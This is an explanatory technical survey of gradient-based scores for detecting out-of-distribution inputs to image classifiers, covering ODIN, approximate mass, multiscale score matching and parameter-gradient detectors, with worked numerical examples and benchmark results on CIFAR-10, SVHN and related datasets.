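# Gradient size as a sign of unfamiliar input: GradNorm and related scores for out-of-distribution detection

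## Background: detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what a gradient measures at test time

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". For example, a network trained to read digits still returns a digit when given a picture of a cat (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022, *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) calls such a wrong answer a silent failure when the model gives it with high confidence.

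Most detectors examine the network's outputs or its internal features. A smaller group uses gradients, the derivatives normally used to train the network. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced the best-known of these, GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of the gradient in the network's last layer.

Several related fields study nearly the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them mainly by their training data. Anomaly detection allows some abnormal examples in the training set, while novelty detection assumes there are none and treats the whole set as a single class. Open-set recognition and OOD detection both start from a classifier with several known classes.

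### The detection problem

A detector computes a score S(x) for a test input x and compares it with a threshold γ. In the convention of Huang and colleagues, a high score indicates a familiar input, so the detector accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ γ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The threshold can be set without OOD data by choosing γ so that the detector accepts a fixed share of ID inputs, usually 95%.

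*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, defines a distribution as OOD when almost all its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. For image classifiers, it uses a simpler test based on labels, in which an image is OOD if its true class is not one the network learned. A blurry photograph of a dog is therefore ID for a network trained to recognize dogs, even if no training photograph was blurry.

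Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD. These datasets contain similar photographs of other objects. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD images as differing from the training data only in content, and far-OOD images as also differing in visual style.

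Neither rule works well on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how difficult they had proved for detectors. Detectors score lower on the near-OOD group partly because of how it was chosen. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead used distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. By this measure, SVHN is moderately distant from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, so the same images can fall into different groups depending on the training set.

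Nearly all the gradient scores are post-hoc methods, which work on an already trained network without changing its weights. Training-based methods change the architecture, the loss or the regularisation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists the practical advantages of the post-hoc approach, chiefly that it preserves accuracy on ID inputs and requires no retraining. However, post-hoc methods depend on the features the network has already learned. According to *BootOOD* (2025), they often plateau when OOD inputs are close in meaning to the known classes.

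### Two metrics on ten inputs

Suppose five ID inputs receive the scores 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five OOD inputs receive 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. There are 25 ID–OOD pairs here. The ID inputs scoring 10, 9 and 8 each score higher than all five OOD inputs (15 pairs), the one scoring 6 is higher than four, and the one scoring 3 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. Chance is 50%. Reversing the sign of every score would turn 84% into 16%, so an AUROC well below 50% means that the score separates ID from OOD inputs but in the wrong direction. This is a real possibility for gradient scores, whose expected direction is in dispute.

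FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it drops to 3, the lowest ID score. The OOD inputs scoring 7, 5 and 4 then pass too, and FPR95 is 60%. Raising the lowest ID score from 3 to 5.5 increases AUROC from 84% to 92% but cuts FPR95 from 60% to 20%. FPR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, so two methods can be close on one metric and differ widely on the other.

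Some benchmarks compute FPR@95 with the classes swapped. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, that gives 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### Logits, softmax and loss

The last linear layer of a classifier takes in a feature vector h and produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_C of the C classes into probabilities:

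pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

For three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Training compares these probabilities with a target distribution t, usually using the cross-entropy, −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ. The target is normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest (a one-hot target). In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 4.07 if the third is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from t to p is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of t, and it is zero when p equals t. If the target is uniform, one third for each class, the cross-entropy is 2.40 and the KL divergence is 1.30. The entropy of a fixed target does not depend on the network, so both quantities have the same gradient, and papers on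 gradient scores use them interchangeably.

Gradient methods usually have to beat three simpler scores:

- Maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed, is the largest of the pₖ.
- The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is −log Σₖ exp(fₖ), which tends to be lower for familiar inputs.
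- The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, is the distance from h to the nearest class mean of the training features, scaled by a covariance matrix that all classes share.

### Why softmax confidence is not enough

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, whatever the input. They measure only how well each class fits relative to the others, so an input that fits every class badly can still get a high probability for the one it fits least badly. The exponential in the softmax magnifies modest differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

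Detection only needs confidence to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, so it can work even when confidence on noise is high. In that same experiment, the AUROC was 90%. Detection was much less reliable when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on Wall Street Journal text, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 61% on weblogs, where average confidence was 93%.

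There is also a theoretical reason to distrust a high top probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays inside a single region. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows in proportion to α, and the top probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear function in any region. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, because bounded pixel values limit how large α can be.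 A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), removes the problem by adding an extra class that dominates far from the data, but this changes the network, so the method is not post-hoc.

The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 14, 11 and 10, but their energies are −4.07 and −14.07. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on an SVHN image, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Their averages over six OOD sets are more mixed. Replacing softmax confidence with energy cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC on SVHN itself fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues later found that no method led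 on every benchmark.

### Two kinds of gradient

A gradient collects the derivatives of one quantity with respect to many others. In training, these are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and the training procedure uses each one to determine which way to move a weight. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes these derivatives, also works on test inputs. A detector can run it on a test input and record the gradient's size without changing the weights. The size is measured by a norm, such as the sum of the derivatives' absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm).

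The derivatives can be taken with respect to the input or with respect to the parameters, and a model with a single weight is enough to show the difference. Let the input be a number x, the weight w, and the predicted probability of "yes" p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). With cross-entropy loss L and a label y that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the derivatives are

∂L/∂x = w (p − y)  and  ∂L/∂w = x (p − y).

Both contain the error, p − y. The input gradient multiplies it by the weight, and the parameter gradient multiplies it by the input.

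If w = 2, x = 1.5 and the label is yes, then p = 0.953, the error is −0.047, the input gradient is −0.095 and the parameter gradient is −0.071. A second model with w = 0.5, given an input of x = 6 with the same label, has the same prediction, error and loss because wx is still 3. But its input gradient is four times smaller and its parameter gradient is four times larger. The input gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input, such as the pixels of an image, while the parameter gradient measures how strongly a training step on that input would change the weights.

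In a deep network, backpropagation computes the input gradient by passing the error back through the weights of every layer. In the last layer's parameter gradient, the feature vector h takes the place of the input x. The derivative for the weight linking feature j to class k is hⱼ (pₖ − tₖ), where pₖ − tₖ is the error for class k. The size of this gradient therefore depends on both the error and how strongly the features respond to the input.

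### The missing label

Every formula above needs a label, but there is none at test time, and an OOD input has no correct label among the known classes. Each gradient method must therefore use a target in place of the label, and the error depends on which target it uses. The table shows this for one input with the same logits as before, 4, 1 and 0.

| Target put into the loss | Error for each class | Sum of absolute errors |
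|---|---|---|
| Predicted class (1, 0, 0) | −0.06, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Uniform distribution (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.60, −0.29, −0.32 | 1.21 |
| All classes at once (1, 1, 1), with a separate yes/no loss for each | −0.02, −0.27, −0.50 | 0.79 |
| Labels drawn from the model's own probabilities | depends on the label drawn | 0.24 on average |

The obvious substitute for the true label is the predicted class, which assumes the network's answer is correct. GradNorm uses a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability. A target that marks every class as correct is not a probability distribution, so it calls for binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class separately as present or absent. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) uses that loss with a "confounding label", its term for a label different from the ordinary ones in training.

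Averaging the gradients over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities gives exactly zero, because the errors cancel. Igoe and colleagues therefore take the size of the gradient for each possible label first, then average the sizes, weighting each by its label's probability.

Descriptions of these methods sometimes differ on both choices. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents GradNorm as the norm of an input gradient at the predicted label, whereas Huang and colleagues defined it with parameter gradients and a uniform target. The difference in target matters because it can determine whether OOD inputs get larger or smaller gradients than ID inputs. Huang and colleagues measured last-layer gradients with both targets and found that ID inputs had larger gradients than OOD inputs under the uniform target, but smaller ones under the predicted class.

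## 2017 to 2020: gradients with respect to the input

ODIN, the detector that inspired GradNorm, uses the gradient of the network's confidence with respect to the input pixels. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* to improve on maximum softmax probability. Its final score is still a softmax probability, and the gradient only determines how ODIN alters the image before the network classifies it a second time.

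### How ODIN works

ODIN processes a test image x in four steps:

1. The network classifies x and returns a predicted class ŷ.
2. ODIN divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, which gives the confidence S(x; T) = exp(f_ŷ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T).
3. It backpropagates log S to the pixels and shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the confidence: x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
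4. The network classifies x̃, and ODIN accepts the image as ID if the largest probability at temperature T is above a threshold.

ODIN's pixel shift reverses a known attack on classifiers, in which small changes to an image lower the score of its correct label. ODIN raises the score of the predicted class, so it doesn't require the correct label.

Temperature scaling requires no gradient and helps for a separate reason. At T = 1000, the value Liang and colleagues used in most experiments, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the ranking of images depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar image gets 4, 1.5 and 1.5. The average gap is 2.5 for both. At T = 1, the dog has a confidence of 0.72 and the unfamiliar image 0.86, so softmax confidence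 wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image higher. At T = 1000, both have a confidence of 0.334, so the dog's resemblance to a cat no longer ranks it below the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where the remaining logits were more spread out on ID images than on OOD images with the same average gap.

### What the pixel shift adds to the score

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓ log S(x; T). Shifting each pixel i by a small amount δᵢ changes log S by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. ODIN sets δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), and gᵢ sign(gᵢ) is the absolute value |gᵢ|, so

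log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁.

To first order, ODIN's score is the log-confidence of the original image plus ε times the L1 norm of its input gradient. Suppose an ID and an OOD image both have a log-confidence of −1.00, with gradient norms of 200 and 100. An ε of 0.0014 raises the ID image's score to −0.72 and the OOD image's to −0.86, which separates them. If the norms were equal, both scores would rise by the same amount and the images would stay tied. If the OOD image had the larger norm, it would wrongly score higher than the ID image. ODIN's shift therefore improves detection only if ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images of similar confidence.

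Liang and colleagues measured these norms on a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. At T = 1000, CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than "most out-of-distribution images". ID images also had larger norms on average than OOD images classified with equal confidence, at both T = 1000 and T = 1.

A high temperature removes one reason for ID images to have smaller gradients than OOD images. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the gradient of the log-confidence has size (w/T)(1 − p), where p is the confidence at temperature T. At T = 1, the error 1 − p shrinks as confidence rises, so very confident predictions tend to have small gradients. For the input with wx = 3, the error is 0.047. At T = 1000, the error is 0.499 for that input and about one half for every ordinary input, so the gradient depends almost entirely on how strongly the logits respond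 to the input.

### How much of ODIN's gain comes from the gradient

ODIN's main results combine temperature scaling with the pixel shift. On random crops of TinyImageNet photographs, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and from 67.8% to 17.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images from that set and testing 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004. For crops from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the best ε on CIFAR-10 networks was 0, so the settings tuned on these crops use temperature scaling alone. The paper also reports results for settings tuned on one OOD set and used on the others, which separate the effect of temperature scaling from that of input perturbation. The table gives FPR95 for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

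| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Temperature scaling only | Temperature scaling and pixel shift (ε = 0.0014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scenes), resized | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement on every set, and Salehi and colleagues likewise conclude that it generally improves separation more than the pixel shift does. The pixel shift removes about half of the remaining errors on the three resized sets but adds errors on LSUN crops. To first order, it would add errors if LSUN crops had larger gradients than CIFAR-10 images of similar confidence. But on networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best ε for the same LSUN crops was 0.0038, close to the top of the search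 range. Whether OOD images have the smaller gradients thus depends on the training set as well as the images.

ODIN gained much less when the OOD images resembled the training data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC rose from 89.0% to 89.8%, and with the roles reversed it rose from 76.1% to 76.7%. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD. In that test, AUROC rose from 76.6% to 77.8%, and the best ε was only 0.0002.

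Needing OOD examples for tuning is a practical weakness, because a detector in use will meet inputs that nobody collected in advance. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original procedure produces a separate ε for each OOD set in the benchmark, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD data.

Huang and colleagues, who included Li from the ODIN paper, found that the pixel shift did not further improve results on ImageNet, so they set ε to 0. Their ODIN results there therefore measure temperature scaling alone. On their main network, temperature scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 76.96% to 72.99% and raised AUROC from 79.29% to 82.56%. They also noted that ODIN uses gradients only implicitly, because its score still comes from the network's output.

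### Approximate mass

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed using the size of an input gradient directly as the score. They started from the observation that a classifier's logits can define a probability density over inputs:

log p(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) − log Z.

The first term is the energy score with its sign reversed. The constant Z, which makes the density integrate to one, would take too much computation to evaluate, but it does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient. Backpropagation therefore gives the exact gradient of log p(x).

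Ordinary classifier training does not make this density match the data, so Grathwohl and colleagues added a second training objective in their joint energy-based model (JEM). It raises the density of real images and lowers the density of images generated from the model itself. Because JEM changes how the classifier is trained, it is not a post-hoc method like ODIN. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard classifier, and its training was unstable enough to need frequent restarts.

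Density alone can mislead a detector because a point may have high density and still lie where samples almost never fall. In high dimensions, a small region of very high density can hold far less total probability than a huge region of moderate density. The region that holds nearly all the probability is the typical set. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that if a high-density point lies outside the typical set, the density around it must be very low, since otherwise the region would hold a lot of probability. The density must then change rapidly near the point, which means a large gradient. Their score, approximate mass, is

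s(x) = −‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖₂.

A large gradient thus counts as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, whereas in ODIN it raises the familiarity score. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) note in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Zhai and colleagues had already used a similar gradient norm in 2016 to find anomalies within a single dataset.

Grathwohl and colleagues compared scores on several models trained on CIFAR-10. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model, and Glow is a normalising flow, which computes its density exactly. The table gives AUROC.

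| Model | Score | SVHN | Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Log density | 67% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM | Approximate mass | 83% | 78% | 82% | 79% |
| JEM | Maximum softmax probability | 89% | 75% | 87% | 79% |
| IGEBM | Log density | 63% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| IGEBM | Approximate mass | 84% | 65% | 55% | 66% |
| Glow | Log density | 5% | 51% | 55% | 57% |
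| Glow | Approximate mass | 95% | 27% | 46% | 29% |
| Glow with class labels | Log density | 7% | 45% | 51% | 53% |
| Glow with class labels | Approximate mass | 47% | 1% | 52% | 59% |

For JEM, approximate mass did better than log density on all four OOD sets. The same network's softmax confidence did better than approximate mass on SVHN and CIFAR-100, equally well on CelebA and slightly worse on the interpolated images. For IGEBM, approximate mass did better than log density on two sets and worse on the other two.

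Approximate mass fails most clearly on Glow. Glow's density ranked almost every SVHN image as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, and approximate mass corrected this. On interpolated images, however, approximate mass had an AUROC of 1% for the version of Glow with class labels, so it separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that neither density nor approximate mass is reliable for models with tractable likelihoods, such as Glow, and that the two scores are anti-correlated for these models.

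The gradient's benefit may shrink when the density itself is a better detector. In *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested approximate mass on a later model, an energy-based classifier that represents each class as a Gaussian cluster in feature space. In the order of the table's columns, approximate mass reached AUROCs of 88%, 79%, 85% and 87%, and log density reached 84%, 75%, 84% and 86%. The gradient therefore added 1 to 4 points, compared with 4 to 16 for JEM.

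### The typical-set argument on a Gaussian

A standard Gaussian in d dimensions is a simple test of the argument. Up to a constant, its log density is −‖x‖²/2, so the gradient is −x and its norm is ‖x‖, the distance from the centre.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. Samples from a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions lie about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre. The standard deviation of that distance is about 0.7, so nearly all samples fall between 53 and 58. The centre is the mode, or point of highest density, and the gradient norm there is 0. Approximate mass therefore ranks the mode as the most familiar point, although samples almost never land near it.

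The score also fails to correct density anywhere else in this example, because density and approximate mass both fall steadily as ‖x‖ grows and therefore rank all points in the same order. The argument wrongly assumes that a high-density point outside the typical set must have low density around it. Around the mode of a Gaussian, density is high in every direction and changes slowly. This region holds little probability because its volume is small. A ball with half the typical radius has 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume of a ball with the full radius.

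Grathwohl and colleagues found something similar when they used copies of a single all-zero image as one of their OOD sets. IGEBM gave this image a higher density than 70% of CIFAR-10 images. Approximate mass did even worse with IGEBM. Its AUROC was 0%, which means that the blank image had a smaller gradient than essentially all the CIFAR-10 images. With JEM, the AUROC was 75%, and numerical problems prevented a result for Glow.

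### Input gradients depend on the coordinates

The size of an input gradient also depends on the input's units. Multiplying every coordinate by the same number divides all gradient norms by that number and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, but rescaling only some coordinates can reverse the ranking.

In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the gradient of the log density has norm 3 at A = (3, 0) and 2 at B = (0, 2), so approximate mass ranks B as more familiar. If the first coordinate is then measured in a unit half as large, its value doubles at every point. A becomes (6, 0), but its gradient norm falls to 1.5, because a step of one new unit covers only half the old distance. B's norm is still 2, so A now ranks as more familiar, even though only the unit has changed. The ranking by density stays the same, because the log density of every point changes by the same constant.

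Nonlinear changes of coordinates can remove the signal. For example, replacing each value of a continuous one-dimensional distribution with the share of the distribution below it makes the distribution uniform between 0 and 1. The density is then constant, so the gradient of its logarithm is zero everywhere inside the interval.

ODIN also depends on the choice of input coordinates. If the pixels are rescaled and the network's first layer is adjusted to compensate, the confidence values stay the same but the gradients change. Similarly, a perturbation of ε = 0.0014 changes the image by a different amount if each colour channel has been divided by its own standard deviation, a common preprocessing step. Neither ODIN nor approximate mass specifies the right coordinates for measuring familiarity.

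### Learning which gradient sizes are normal

Mahmood and colleagues modeled the gradient norms of ID inputs instead of using a fixed rule that large gradients mean unfamiliar inputs. Their method, multiscale score matching analysis, is named after a branch of statistics in which "score" means the gradient of the log density with respect to the input.

The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a very low density tends to produce a large norm. But the norm can miss an outlier that lies in a flat region or on a small isolated peak, where the gradient of p is itself close to zero. In one test, a model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, produced large norms for CIFAR-10 images, but its norms for MNIST digits were about the same as for clothing.

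Smoothing the density by adding Gaussian noise to the data can reveal such outliers. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this using a one-dimensional distribution with a main peak near 10, a sparse region near 30 and a small outlying peak near 50. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 10, points near 50 still have small gradients. With a standard deviation of 20, the main peak spreads far enough to give those points a gradient towards it. That much noise also makes some outliers between 10 and 30 hard to distinguish from ID points, so no single noise level works for every outlier.

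The full method has three stages:

1. A neural network learns to estimate the gradient of the log density at ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 1 down to 0.01. It needs only ID images, without labels.
2. For each training image, the method records the norm of the estimated gradient at every noise level, which gives a list of ten numbers.
3. A simpler model learns where these lists lie for ID images. The paper tries a mixture of Gaussians, a normalising flow and a search for the nearest training examples. At test time, an image is OOD if its list of norms falls outside the usual region.

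The method can therefore flag norms that are too small as well as too large. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to a standard Gaussian increases its variance to 1 + σ² in each direction, so the gradient norm at x becomes ‖x‖/(1 + σ²). In 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample has norms of about 55.4 at σ = 0.01 and 27.7 at σ = 1. The mode has a norm of 0 at every noise level, far from the norms of the training data, so the method would flag it.

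Learning the usual norms from the training images also removes part of the dependence on coordinates, because rescaling the inputs changes those norms too. Some dependence remains because the noise and the norms are still defined in the chosen coordinates. Two images with very different gradients can also have the same ten norms.

The results were much stronger than those of approximate mass. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, AUROC was 95.5% with the Gaussian mixture, 96.7% with the flow and 99.1% with nearest neighbours, while Grathwohl and colleagues reported 83% for approximate mass on JEM. On resized TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images, the Gaussian mixture and the flow both had an FPR95 of 0.0%, compared with 3.8% to 7.5% for ODIN. Mahmood and colleagues used the same noise levels throughout and did not tune them on OOD data. Their main comparisons do not include CIFAR-100, the OOD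 set on which ODIN improved CIFAR-10 detection only slightly.

A medical test used brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 as ID data and scans of younger children as OOD data. AUROC was 99.9% for one-year-olds, 99.7% for two-year-olds, 96.1% for four-year-olds and 95.0% for six-year-olds. FPR95 changed more, rising from 0.2% at age one to 30.5% at age six. Detection got harder with age because older children's brains look more like those in the training set.

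Mahmood and colleagues also varied the number of noise levels. Ten worked about as well as fifteen or twenty, but three were too few, and a single large noise level did worse than the full range. These results support their case for using several levels. However, their method differs from ODIN and JEM in more than its use of gradients. It trains a separate network to model the data and another model to interpret that network's gradient norms, so the experiments do not show how much these norms would add to an ordinary classifier.

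### Opposite directions, different functions

A large input gradient makes an image look more familiar in ODIN but less familiar in approximate mass. Both methods can be right because they differentiate different functions. ODIN uses the log-confidence of the predicted class, which depends only on differences between logits. Approximate mass uses log Σₖ exp(fₖ), which also depends on the logits' overall level.

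Adding the same function a(x) to every logit of a classifier leaves its predictions and ODIN's gradients unchanged. The log density changes by a(x), apart from a constant, and its gradient changes by ∇ₓa(x). A suitable a(x) could therefore make a given image appear either more or less familiar under approximate mass. Ordinary classifier training does not constrain a(x), because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. JEM's additional objective constrains it by fitting the density to the data, and some later methods train a network directly to have small input gradients.

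The two gradients differ most for confident predictions at T = 1, where the same image can have a large gradient for one function and a very small gradient for the other. If one class has nearly all the probability, log Σₖ exp(fₖ) almost equals that class's logit, and the gradient used in approximate mass is almost the full gradient of the logit. The log-confidence is the logit minus log Σₖ exp(fₖ), so its gradient is usually close to zero.

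## From 2018: large parameter gradients read as a sign of novelty

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights determines how far a training step on one input would move them. A large step may mean that the network has not learned to represent inputs of that kind, which would make a large parameter gradient a sign of novelty.

Researchers have used gradients to measure a trained classifier's uncertainty since at least 2018, when Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk published *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. Their paper is the earliest of three such works listed in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, by Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib (2020), sets out the argument that large parameter gradients are a sign of novelty.

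### The argument from weight updates

A training step changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇J(θ), where J is the loss and η the learning rate. The length of the step is η times the norm of the gradient. Lee and AlRegib treat this length as a distance between the models before and after the update. They argue that a fully trained network should not need drastic updates for inputs similar to its training data.

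Computing the gradient requires a label, and they chose one that was absent from the training data. In their example, a classifier for dogs and horses has to fit the label "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has features that describe it and only has to connect them to the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the update should be larger.

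The argument has two gaps. Training reduces the loss for the labels in the training set, and no training image had the label "car", so nothing in training made this particular gradient small for familiar images.

The other gap is that a gradient measures how steep the loss is at the current weights, and a steeper loss doesn't always require a larger change in the weights. The one-weight model from the first section, p = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), shows this. Suppose w starts at 0 and the label is yes. For x = 1.5, the gradient has size 0.75, and w must rise to 2 for p to reach 0.953. For x = 6, the gradient has size 3, but w only has to rise to 0.5 to reach the same p. Igoe and colleagues challenged the novelty interpretation with an experiment in 2022.

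### How Lee and AlRegib's detector works

The method turns each image into a list of gradient norms and trains a second network to classify the lists:

1. The classifier computes the logits f₁, …, f_C, and binary cross-entropy compares them with a confounding label that marks every class as correct. With σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), the sigmoid function, the loss is J = −(1/C) Σₖ log σ(fₖ).
2. Backpropagation computes the gradient of J for every set of parameters in the network, such as the weights or the biases of one layer.
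3. The squared L2 norm of each gradient becomes one number in the list.
4. A detector with two fully connected layers classifies the list as familiar or unfamiliar.

Lee and AlRegib computed these lists for test images from the ID and OOD datasets. They used 40% of the lists to train the detector, 40% for validation and 20% for the final test.

The detector learns which norms are large or small on unfamiliar images, so a high AUROC shows that the norms differ between the two datasets, but not that they are larger on unfamiliar images.

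### The last-layer formula does not fix the direction

In the last layer, the derivative for the weight linking feature j to class k is

∂J/∂Wⱼₖ = (1/C) hⱼ (σ(fₖ) − 1).

The sum of the absolute values over all weights is 1/C times the product of a feature factor, Σⱼ |hⱼ|, and an output factor, Σₖ (1 − σ(fₖ)), which depends only on the logits. The squared L2 norm splits in the same way, with 1/C and the terms of each sum squared. The table gives the output factor for three sets of logits in a ten-class network.

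| Logits | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for one class, −1 for the other nine | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 12 for one class, 1 for the other nine | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 0 for all ten | 5.0 | 2.5 |

An ID image usually has one logit well above the rest, while an OOD image may have nearly equal logits. If their features were equal, an ID image with logits of 10 and −1 would have a larger gradient than an OOD image with logits of 0, contrary to the novelty argument. Adding 2 to every logit of the ID image would make its gradient the smaller of the two without changing its softmax probabilities.

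The classifiers in these experiments were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which does not directly control the overall level of the logits. The feature factor can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the weights and activations of many layers, so only measurement can show whether unfamiliar images produce larger or smaller gradients there.

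### Measured layer by layer

Lee and AlRegib's measurements on a network trained on MNIST supported the novelty argument. The network's gradients were smaller for MNIST digits than for images from CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, LSUN and SVHN, and the gap was clearer in some layers than in others. The loss values for MNIST and the other datasets overlapped much more than the gradients did.

In a 2023 follow-up, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with one convolutional layer from each block of a ResNet-18. The activation norms overlapped across datasets in every layer shown, while the gradient norms separated MNIST from the rest. The plots show averages per class, so they hide the variation between individual images, which a detector has to handle.

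The gap was smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and smaller still for one trained on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the training data, since a network that has learned more varied features needs to change less to represent something new. They call the missing capacity the network's "purview". However, the ImageNet network classified only 32% of its own test images correctly, compared with 98% for the MNIST network. The gap may have shrunk partly because the ImageNet network fitted even familiar images badly.

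### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table gives the AUROCs that Lee and AlRegib reported for a ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis column is for the full version of that method, which perturbs the input and combines features from several layers.

| ID | OOD | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gradient norms with trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.3% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
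| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.1% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 93.2% |
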